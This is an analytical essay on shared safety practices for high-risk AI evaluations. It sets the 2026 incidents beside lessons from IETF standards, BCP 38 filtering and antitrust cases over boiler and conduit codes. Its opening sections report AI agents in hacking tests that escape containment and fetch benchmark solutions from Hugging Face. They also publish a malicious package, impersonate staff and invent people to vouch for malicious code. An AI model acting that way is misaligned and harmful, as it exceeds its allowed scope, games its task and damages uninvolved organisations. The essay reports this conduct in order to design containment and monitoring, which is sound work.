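# What the history of industry standard-setting predicts for shared AI evaluation safety practices

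## The 2026 evaluation accidents and the call for shared practices

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run evaluations before a model's release. Most could not hurt anyone, because the model just answers exam questions or writes a program, and the tester scores the result. A *high-risk evaluation* tests a dangerous ability and could itself cause harm. The usual example is a hacking test in which the tester has switched off the model's normal safeguards.

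During 2026 several tests of this kind affected people and companies who had no part in them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then promised to work with others on *shared evaluation practices*, meaning common rules for running high-risk evaluations safely, covering isolation, internet access, monitoring, stopping and incident reporting. Three AI companies also began to plan a standards body. Internet engineers, chemical makers, nuclear operators, card networks, geneticists, power companies, stockbrokers and auditors all wrote rules for their own members long before this, with very uneven results. Their record is decent evidence about what rules for AI testing might achieve.

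### Why testers switch safeguards off

A *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable AI models, normally releases a model with classifiers, which are filters that check its inputs and outputs and block things like malware. Testing with the filters on is useful, but it mostly measures how good the filters are and reveals little about what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way past them. So testers turn the filters off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, calls this common practice in its *Incident Report* (2026).

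Internet access is more contentious. In a typical hacking test, called a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the tester hides a piece of information on a simulated network and tells an agent to break in and get it. An agent is a model connected to tools that works through many steps by itself. Real attackers download tools and look things up during an attack. Irregular, a security firm that leading developers hire to test models before release, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some scenarios are unrealistic without internet access, and that a test that understates the danger defeats its own purpose.

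With the filters off, safety depends entirely on *containment*, the measures that keep a test and the system being tested from affecting anything outside the test. Hacking tests are unusually hard to contain because they reward an agent for persistence and for finding routes nobody planned. Testers also run them thousands of times, so even a very rare failure will eventually occur.

### The accidents from July to October

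Over a weekend in July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's own detection system caught it. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agent had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking benchmark. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with their safeguards reduced. The models escaped an isolated environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and went to get them. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its side, but Hugging Face was already containing the break-in by the time the two companies spoke.

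That disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own records. It began on 23 July and found incidents the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six of 141,006 runs. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it put a malicious package on a public software registry for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package, and a security company lost credentials as a result. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic told the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

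All three happened in test environments that Irregular ran. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, when in fact it did. Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. The firm notified OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's running log of what he calls accidental cyberattacks (Willison, 2026). Google knew by July that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but it confirmed the hacks only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* got in touch. Google reasoned that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

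The published accounts of what went wrong at Irregular are not entirely consistent. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two firms, while Meta blames a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which its engineers invented a company name that turned out to match a real website. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved that name. Irregular may be referring only to that one, but the published accounts don't make this clear.

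AISI's accident differed in that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff shut the runs down within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

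On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to a *New York Times* report that Willison quotes, they had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) described three events that month in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff, though they got no private data. Those agents came from an alignment evaluation involving a firm called Trajectory Labs. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its makers intend, so a rule covering only hacking tests would not have applied.

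Some of the evidence came from people with no connection to the developers. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a web security service. They found that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions since at least 6 March. They also found three attempts to hack public data providers, one of them an Australian government website. They link at least part of this activity to OpenAI. They published their findings on 23 September, more than six months after the earliest activity they are confident about.

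Some of this may not have been evaluation. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face accident starts with a training run, which Willison takes to mean that the models were still in training when they broke out. If so, shared practices that applied only to evaluations would not cover the accident that started the discussion.

### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and set itself three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a rethink of how it designs them. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could restart most of the work. Staff must now justify internet access case by case. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier and weaker models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

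Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), of 31 August, contains the nearest thing so far to a draft shared practice. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to the following:

- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies the seal before every evaluation.
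- Before the real runs, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task is solvable. Agents that face an impossible task tend to look for some other way to finish it, and AISI also found that faulty task instructions had played a part in its accident.
- The prompt states what is in scope and what is out, as an instruction ("you should not access the internet") and not as a description of the set-up, which may be wrong.
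- A monitor that knows the scope watches the whole run, alerts a human and ends the exercise if the model goes outside it.

Anthropic has since resumed outside hacking tests under these practices, and says that it follows them in its own tests too.

OpenAI first responded in July by tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". In remarks that Willison quotes, the company's chief strategy officer later described additional monitoring that lets staff step in immediately and stop training if a model misuses the internet.

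AISI and Anthropic settled on much the same practices: allowing internet access only as an exception, using a monitor that can interrupt a test, and checking that the task works. That agreement makes a common standard look easy to write, but following it could slow developers down. AISI's pause lasted about two months. Irregular says that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a developer that insists on slower, more careful tests loses time to any rival that doesn't.

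### What a shared practice would contain

The accidents and the remedies together suggest six items. Each is listed with the evidence an outsider would have to see before believing that a tester had complied.

| A shared practice would require | An outsider would have to check |
|---|---|
| A rule for which tests count as high-risk, training runs included | The full list of tests and runs, with those the developer rated low-risk |
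| No internet access by default, and a written reason for each exception | The network as it stands on the day, since everyone at Irregular's end and Anthropic's had the wrong idea of it |
| Written limits on targets and actions, and a task that the model can solve within them | The actual prompt, and a worked solution |
| Live monitoring, and a named person who can stop the run | Logs of alarms, and the time from each alarm to the stop |
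| A written split of duties between developer and outside tester | The contract between them |
| Deadlines for telling victims, other testers and the public, and searches of old runs | Transcripts of runs in which nobody reported a problem |

The last row is the hardest because a tester that reports no accidents may not have looked for any. Evidence of the April break-in was in Anthropic's records for about three months before somebody searched for it and found it in a day. Reviewing a small sample would probably have missed the bad runs. There were six in 141,006, so a reviewer who reads a random 1% of the transcripts has roughly a 6% chance of seeing any of them, and one who reads 10% will still miss them all slightly more than half the time. Anthropic says it mostly reviewed samples before July. It has since searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts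 to find four models* reports a new total of four accidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

Automated review of everything is possible, but Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of what the model is supposed to be doing in a hacking test, because the log is full of hacking.

An outside investigator also depends on the developer for access. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face accident. OpenAI could redact their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. This arrangement is respectable and much better than no outside review, but the inspection took place after the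 accident and at OpenAI's invitation. Anthropic and AISI have both said they plan to use METR for their own reviews too, which leaves much of the outside checking in this field to one organisation.

### OpenAI's promise and Irregular's white paper

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) published its account of the AISI and Irregular accidents and committed to working with the rest of the industry on "shared practices for conducting high-risk evaluations safely". It said it would convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI labs "in the coming weeks", and review its own dealings with outside testers. The topics it listed match most of the table above, including how to decide on requests for internet access, when to stop a test and how to notify people of an incident.

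Irregular plans an open white paper on best practice for running hacking tests securely, and OpenAI has said that it will take part. The paper is meant to address internet access before release, a question the firm thinks the field urgently needs to settle. It is somewhat awkward for the firm at the centre of several accidents to draft the rules with one of its own customers, but few people know as much about how these tests fail.

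OpenAI promised meetings and Irregular promised a document, but neither promised that anyone would check whether testers follow it. A lack of documents was not really the problem. AISI (2026) lists publications that include a toolkit for sandboxing agents, from August 2025, and a benchmark of sandbox escapes, from March 2026. On 23 July, two days before its accident began, AISI announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that an international network of government institutes, to which it belongs, had completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI knew about as much about containment as anyone, but it left internet access open because nobody had revisited an old decision.

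Australia's government has since issued guidance titled *Securing AI testing environments*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI offers to help industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not seek to mandate anything.

### Terms, and what to ask of each case

A *standard* is a written, agreed way of doing something. It is binding only when a contract, a condition of funding or a law requires people to follow it. Anthropic's list for outside testers could become binding fairly easily, since Anthropic decides who gets its unreleased models. A *standards body* is an organisation that writes standards, whether or not it can enforce them. A *self-regulatory organisation* is a body that an industry runs or pays for. It writes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them, often under government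 supervision. A *public backstop* is a government body that can approve, reject or enforce a private body's rules, or replace that body.

*Compliance verification* means checking whether a firm does what the standard requires. The firm can report on itself, its peers can review it, a public inspector can visit, or an *assessor* can examine it. An assessor is an outside firm or person who checks compliance and issues a finding. The firm under assessment often pays the assessor.

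*Capture* occurs when a standards body or regulator moves away from its stated purpose and towards the interests of some of those it governs. This can happen without corruption. If the largest developers write a containment rule that only they can afford to follow, small testing firms may disappear, even though the developers may sincerely believe the rule has made testing safer.

*Harm to outsiders*, which economists call an externality, is damage that falls on people other than the firm that could have prevented it. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced its credentials because of a test that it had not agreed to and did not know about. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hoped that the accident would bring the industry together "because everyone's interests are very aligned". Developers do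 share an interest in avoiding scandal, but each must pay for its own careful testing, while the damage from a leaky test falls largely on others. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, tried to shift some of the burden back to OpenAI. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences and for the details of the hack, though no rule obliged OpenAI to provide either.

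Whether an industry's rules protect outsiders therefore depends on how the body behind them works, and five questions get at most of that:

1. Why did it form? An accident, a threat of legislation and a plain commercial need for compatible parts give firms different reasons to join, and different reasons to stay once the pressure fades.
2. Who gains from compliance? A firm that profits from following a rule needs little policing, while a firm that follows it only for the sake of strangers probably needs a lot.
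3. Who checks, and who pays them? In the AI cases so far the checkers have been the testers themselves, invited guests, journalists and volunteers reading public logs.
4. What does a breach cost? The price might be a fine, the loss of a contract, expulsion or a bad week in the press.
5. What did government do? It may have stood aside, threatened to step in, supervised the private body or taken over its work, and the timing matters as much as the choice.

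## Internet standards: adoption without enforcement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. It cannot make anyone follow them, but nearly every phone, laptop and server follows the main ones. Network operators have been much slower to adopt some IETF advice that costs little and would make the internet safer. The difference depends mainly on who benefits from compliance.

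### How the IETF makes a standard

Twenty-one researchers with US government funding held the first IETF meeting in San Diego in January 1986. People from outside the government programmes could attend from that October, and anyone has been able to since. In 1993 the IETF stopped being federally supported and attached itself to the Internet Society, a non-profit. The founders started the IETF because they had different makes of computer on different networks and needed them to work together, not because of an accident or a threatened law.

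The IETF has no formal members. People join a mailing list and speak for themselves, although their employers usually pay for their time. The IETF therefore cannot fine or expel a company, and it does not inspect products.

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, set out the procedure that the IETF still largely uses. Engineers call this document RFC 2026, after the numbered "Request for Comments" series in which the IETF publishes. In outline:

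1. An author posts an Internet-Draft. Anybody can do this, and a draft has no official standing.
2. A working group, which handles one subject, decides whether to adopt the draft. From then on the group controls the text.
3. The group argues over the draft, mostly on a public mailing list. Its chairs then hold a last call for objections and judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus".
4. An area director, who oversees the working groups in one field, reviews the result. The whole IETF gets a last call of its own, and the directors decide together as the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG).
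5. An editor publishes the text as an RFC.

Some RFCs are standards, some are informational, and others describe a "best current practice" (BCP), often advice on how to run a network. A standard starts as a Proposed Standard, for which Bradner's rules usually require no working implementation. To advance, it needs at least two independent implementations that work with each other, but many widely used standards are never put forward for advancement.

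David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, said in 1992 that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Running code means that a draft carries more weight once programmers have implemented it and found its flaws. Rough consensus is harder to define. Under the IETF's older guidelines, agreement from 51% of a working group is not enough, 99% is more than enough, and the chair judges cases in between.

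Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus* (RFC 7282), argued that the chair should ask whether the group has understood and answered each objection, and that the number of people on each side hardly matters. The group may then go ahead even if the person who raised an objection is not satisfied. On this view, five supporters and a hundred opponents might amount to rough consensus, and a hundred supporters and five opponents might not if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. Working groups often hum for or against a proposal so that the chair can gauge opinion without counting hands, but Resnick complained that people had begun to treat the hum as a vote. A 2013 review of Resnick's draft objected that it changed the IETF's practice while claiming only to clarify it.

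### Why firms follow most of the rules

If a browser maker replaced standard encryption with its own, its browser could not open anyone else's websites, and its users would soon leave. Departing from the standard hurts the firm immediately, so no inspector has to detect it. For standards of this kind, checking compliance is largely a matter of seeing whether the connection works.

Firms sometimes adopt a standard before it is approved. Browsers and websites are now moving to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The IESG approved the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* only on 18 June 2026, and it has since appeared as RFC 10024. By the time of the approval, browsers had offered its main method for some time. Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026), a German system administrator's review of the change, cites figures from Cloudflare, a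 company that relays traffic for many websites. About 70% of browser traffic to Cloudflare uses the new encryption, but only about 15% of the websites' own servers use it when Cloudflare connects to them.

These percentages measure different things, as Kernel-Error points out, but the gap is still informative. A few browser makers can update almost everyone, while each server's owner has to act separately. Nothing breaks for an owner who doesn't update, because if the browser and server don't both support the new method, they fall back on an old one. The need to interoperate keeps firms compatible, but it does not make them upgrade or make them safe.

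### Forged addresses and BCP 38

Every packet of data carries a destination address and a source address. Routers use the destination to forward the packet and mostly don't check the source, so a sender can write a false one. An attacker can send small requests to thousands of servers under the victim's address, and the servers then overwhelm the victim with much longer replies. In February 2018, an attack of this kind hit GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 1.35 terabits of data per second.

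Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie's RFC 2827, which the IETF published in May 2000 as BCP 38, describes a way to block packets with forged source addresses. The network where a packet starts can check its source address against those its customers hold, and drop the packet if it doesn't match. The filter has to sit near the sender because forgeries become hard to spot further along the route, where traffic from many networks mixes.

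Most equipment can filter out packets with forged source addresses. But the network operator has to configure the filter and keep it current, and a mistake cuts off paying customers, particularly those who connect through two providers at once. The operator gets very little in return, because the filter stops its customers from attacking other networks but doesn't protect them from attack. An operator that skips the filter also runs little risk of blame, since a forged packet hides where it came from.

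Checking is difficult for the same reason. Nobody can tell from outside whether a network filters its outgoing traffic, so the test has to start inside. The Spoofer project, now run by CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego, has run such tests since 2005. The researchers thought an academic project was unlikely ever to set up measurements in every network, so they wrote a program for volunteers to download (Internet Society, 2017). It sends packets with forged addresses from the volunteer's network to the researchers' server. If any arrive, nothing filtered them. The program also measures how many routers a forged packet can pass before one of them drops it.

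*Spoofer Project* (Luckie, 2017), a message to network operators from the project's lead researcher, reported tests from 400 to 500 internet addresses a day. Luckie published the results for each network and had spent nearly a year emailing the operators whose networks failed. In the year to August 2019, nineteen years after BCP 38, at least a quarter of the networks in the project's data still let forged packets out. By then, operators had fixed 352 of the small address blocks that had failed a test, but roughly ten times as many remained unfixed.

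The true picture could be better or worse, because the sample includes only networks where somebody chose to run the program. CAIDA itself calls the data incomplete and representative only of the volunteers' networks. A later scan, which didn't need volunteers, tested for a related filter that blocks forged packets on their way *into* a network. It covered more than 90% of the internet's networks and found that 72.4% of all networks lacked the filter, whereas Spoofer's volunteers had identified only 2.4%.

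Economics alone doesn't easily explain that result, since an inbound filter protects the operator that installs it. Neglect must account for part of the gap. It also contributed to AISI's accident, where nobody had revisited an old decision about internet access.

### A voluntary club and a cautious government

In 2014 a group of operators, supported by the Internet Society, tried to close the gap themselves by starting Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a programme whose members publicly commit to a short list of good practices. It has attracted more than a thousand participants. Three of its four commitments for network operators are compulsory, but the fourth, blocking forged source addresses, is only a recommendation, and it is the one from which members had least to gain. Luckie's team found in 2019 that MANRS members were no more likely than other operators to filter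 these addresses properly, though the programme may well have helped with its other aims.

The US government has concentrated on a related problem, the security of internet routing. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept these announcements without checking them, so a false one can divert traffic. In June 2024 the Federal Communications Commission proposed that the nine largest broadband providers write confidential plans for securing their announcements and report their progress every quarter. That September the White House published a roadmap that urged all networks to adopt cryptographic checks on announcements and set a target for preparing the government's own addresses. An executive order in January 2025 directed civilian agencies to register their addresses.

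None of these measures would require operators to filter forged source addresses. They are also mild, consisting of a proposed reporting requirement, some advice, and instructions to the government's own agencies. A quarter-century of patchy compliance with BCP 38 did not lead to a mandate, perhaps because the damage falls on a different victim each time and is hard to trace to a particular network.

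### Who decides what counts as consensus

The IETF's longest recent dispute suggests that a standards body can be worth capturing even if it cannot enforce anything. The dispute concerns Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website.

Two computers setting up an encrypted connection first agree on a secret key. A large enough quantum computer could break the usual way of doing this, and an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in August 2024, should resist quantum attack, but it is much newer than the older methods and has had less scrutiny. A "hybrid" runs ML-KEM alongside an older method and combines the results, so an attacker has to break both. RFC 10024 covers hybrids. The dispute is over a separate draft for using ML-KEM alone.

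The TLS working group's chairs asked on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt that draft, and two weeks later declared that the group had agreed. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who designed the older method in the most popular hybrid, complained the same day. On his blog, cr.yp.to (2025), he compared the plan to standardising cars without seatbelts alongside cars with them. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, lists objections that the draft creates security risks, violates the working group's charter and breaks BCP 188, the IETF policy that treats mass surveillance as an attack. He also blames the influence of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency.

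Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, replied the next day and the chairs two days after that, but neither reply satisfied Bernstein. In June he sent a formal complaint to the area directors. Wouters declined to process it, partly because it contained a passage denying the IETF the right to modify Bernstein's text. He also objected that Bernstein's email filter might ask people who replied to agree to pay $250. In the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the directors ruled that the copyright passage was grounds for refusing a complaint but the email filter was not. They also held that they may discuss appeals in private as long as they publish the decision and their reasons. They denied the appeal and invited Bernstein to file again.

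Bernstein appealed again within the deadline. On 31 October the IESG (2025) passed Wouters the one question that nobody had formally answered, which was whether the chairs had been right to declare rough consensus. Wouters had stayed out of the IESG's handling of both appeals, but he had already responded to the substance of Bernstein's complaint in April, so he was not a new reviewer.

Wouters upheld the chairs' decision. Of 30 people who took part, 23 had favoured adoption, six had opposed it and one was ambivalent. He reasoned that nobody knew of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that many buyers have to follow NIST's choices, that products already used the method, and that publishing an RFC would let the IETF attach a warning. The opponents' main argument was that a backup adds almost no overhead and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Wouters attributed this largely to personal views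 about risk. That seems too quick, since a backup is meant to cover unknown flaws, and counting supporters does not rebut the argument for having one.

*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes what happened after the working group adopted the draft. The group's first last call ended in December 2025 without consensus to publish, and it took two more last calls before a chair, Joseph Salowey, declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. Salowey put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When the head of the European Commission's post-quantum team asked how the chairs had weighed the responses, Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". The IESG's *Last Call* then opened the draft to comment from the whole IETF until 13 August.

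Bernstein bases his charge of capture largely on who took part and who hears the appeals. In *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026), he counts 82 objectors and reports that six NSA employees spoke in favour of publication in the latest round. An appeal goes from the area director to the IESG and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior IETF committee. Bernstein writes that employees of defence contractors hold a majority on the board, but he counts Google, Cisco and Comcast as defence contractors. The board denied his appeal in June 2026. According to a clarification reproduced in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, the board did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion.

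Others in that discussion defended the IETF. One wrote that the process isn't a vote, and that chairs can ignore dozens of newcomers who turn up only to object. Another thought both sides had tried to stack the vote, a common complaint in standards bodies that do count votes.

The evidence that the NSA captured the process is fairly weak. The draft is informational, and the IETF will mark its methods with an "N" in its registry, meaning it takes no position on their suitability. The IETF does recommend the hybrid. If the NSA steered the process, it won little more than permission for the methods to be used. Several industry groups had also asked for the document, including the one that writes the Wi-Fi standards.

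The evidence for poor accountability is stronger. Ivezic thinks the working group's answer is defensible but faults how the chairs counted, because they published a fraction and then would not explain how they had chosen the people in it. This matters because buyers' decisions give an RFC force, although the IETF cannot enforce it. Kernel-Error notes that Germany's cybersecurity agency said it would recommend two of the hybrids once the IETF had published the relevant RFC. A purchasing department that sees an RFC for ML-KEM alone may never look up the "N" in the registry.

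### Which rules for AI testing would spread unaided

Some parts of a shared evaluation practice resemble interoperability standards. An outside tester that works for several developers would save effort if they all used the same contract terms and the same formats for scope statements, logs, and incident reports. Checking that a task is solvable is also worth the effort, because a broken task wastes the run and produces a misleading score. Testers would probably adopt these practices without much pressure, though more slowly than browser makers adopt encryption, since a test with a nonstandard log format still runs.

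The items that protect outsiders look more like BCP 38. Cutting off internet access, paying someone to watch a run and stop it, searching old transcripts and telling victims promptly all take the tester's time or hurt its reputation, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face's staff. The same is true of an honest rule about which tests count as high-risk, because a developer that rates a test as low-risk avoids the other requirements. A voluntary programme might well do what MANRS did and make the easy items compulsory while only recommending the burdensome ones.

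AI developers have more to lose than network operators. A forged packet is rarely traced to the network that let it out, whereas the press named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But developers face this risk only if someone traces the accident to them. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had broken in until OpenAI came forward, and Google confirmed its own cases only after a newspaper asked.

Internet isolation is at least easy to test with a method like Spoofer's. A small program inside the test environment could try to reach an outside server by every route it was programmed to try, and the server would record any attempt that got through. This would catch an open connection like the one at Irregular, but not a route that only a very capable model could find. Volunteers would again be a poor sample, so someone would have to require the check. Anthropic already asks outside testers to verify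 that the environment is isolated before every evaluation of its unreleased models, and it could also ask for the server's records.

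## Boilers and electrical conduit: standards turned against competitors

The evidence that the NSA captured an IETF working group is mostly circumstantial. Two older American cases are better documented. In each, an established manufacturer used a respected standards body to shut out a competitor's product, the competitor sued, and the court's opinion describes step by step how the manufacturer did it. Both cases reached the US Supreme Court, whose rulings still limit what competitors, including AI companies, can do when they write safety rules together.

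### The boiler letter

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat and even explode. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by stopping the fuel. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the US market for these devices when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s. Hydrolevel used a different design, with a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges, so it could drop below the probe briefly while the overall level was still safe, and Hydrolevel built in a short time delay to allow for this.

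The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code, which 46 states had adopted by the time of the case. The code required a cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge. Volunteers interpreted the code, and many of them worked for the companies it affected. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that dealt with cutoffs.

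According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the scheme began in early 1971, after a large gas company switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and they worded it to get a no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. An ASME employee passed the letter to Hardin, as was usual for the subcommittee's chairman, so he answered a letter he had helped draft. He treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. The employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it out on ASME stationery on 29 April.

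According to the answer, a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. But a probe mounted high enough would stop the fuel in time, even with the delay. Even so, McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By the time ASME considered the complaint, James was chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not forbid delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After the *Wall Street Journal* covered the affair in 1974, ASME investigated, did not discover that James had helped write the original question, and commended him for being forthright. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee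 in 1975. Hydrolevel sued within months, but before the trial it had sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost. The trial court awarded $7.5 million, an appeals court sent the award back as excessive, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability six to three. Five of the six held that a standards body is liable when its volunteers break antitrust law with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it. The body is liable even if it didn't approve the scheme or gain from it. The five reasoned that if ASME were liable only for schemes it had approved, it would have good reason not to find out about them.

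Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected that no procedure can reliably stop a dishonest volunteer, and that the trial court's judgment against ASME, a non-profit, was more than nine times what the two companies behind the scheme had paid between them. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell thought it might stop answering them. He was right that the judgment was unfair, but he was less convincing about procedures, since the letter contained an error that a careful second reader could have caught. After the affair, ASME began publishing its interpretations and found a few that needed technical correction.

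### The conduit vote

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Almost all of it was steel in 1980, when Indian Head began offering a plastic version that was more flexible and, it claimed, cheaper to install. There was some scientific reason to worry that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire.

Indian Head needed approval for plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revises every three years. The code was voluntary, but 25 states had adopted it word for word and 19 others with small changes. Many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not follow it. An NFPA expert panel approved the proposal, which then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

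The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and others in the steel industry then recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against plastic. Allied brought 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

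Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which ruled that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued Allied. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule and found that it had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million in lost profits, which antitrust law automatically triples. By then the NFPA had approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code, and it extended the approval to all buildings in 1987.

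Allied's defence relied on the *Noerr* doctrine, from a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court case, which lets competitors lobby government together, even to harm a rival. Allied argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying because so many governments adopt the code. The trial judge agreed and threw out the verdict, but an appeals court reinstated it, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision by seven votes to two. The majority held that a company with a financial interest has no such immunity when it helps to decide a private body's standard. The ruling covered cases where the body's members include market participants and the harm comes from the standard itself, not from its adoption into law.

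Justice Byron White, dissenting, pointed out that the steel companies could have lobbied a state legislature without liability if it had written the code itself. He also worried that an honest engineer with sound evidence about toxic fumes would hurt Indian Head just as much by winning the argument, and might have to convince a jury that his motives were pure. The majority replied that companies could still present accurate evidence to an impartial body. That assurance protects a witness better than a committee member with a vote, and in a young field the people who know the most usually work for the companies affected.

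### How a safety rule shuts out a rival

Most buyers can't assess a boiler probe or the fumes from burning plastic, so they rely on the standards body. McDonnell & Miller and the steel companies therefore didn't have to persuade customers that the rival product was worse. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on, praising his "efforts and skill in influencing the various code making bodies".

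The rules looked neutral, and even cautious. A cutoff should act immediately, and a builder should use only conduit that experts consider safe. But an established product usually meets the rule already, because its makers helped write it or the drafters had that product in mind. A newcomer has to ask for an interpretation or an amendment, and its competitors may sit on the committee that answers. Those competitors may also partly believe their safety argument, as Allied did, which makes it hard to distinguish capture of the committee from real concern about safety.

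Standards for AI testing could be used against competitors in the same way. Suppose a standard required an "isolated" test environment and a small testing firm had built an unusual one. A developer deciding whether to hire the firm would ask the standards body whether the environment counted as isolated, and the person who answered might well work for a larger testing firm or another developer. Critics already argue that a proposed AI standards body would shut out small and open-model developers.

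### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, expects them to be open to anyone affected, to balance interests, to consider objections and to hear appeals. For safety standards, it usually considers the deciding group balanced if no single interest, such as manufacturers, makes up more than a third of it. The table shows how the common safeguards apply to the two schemes.

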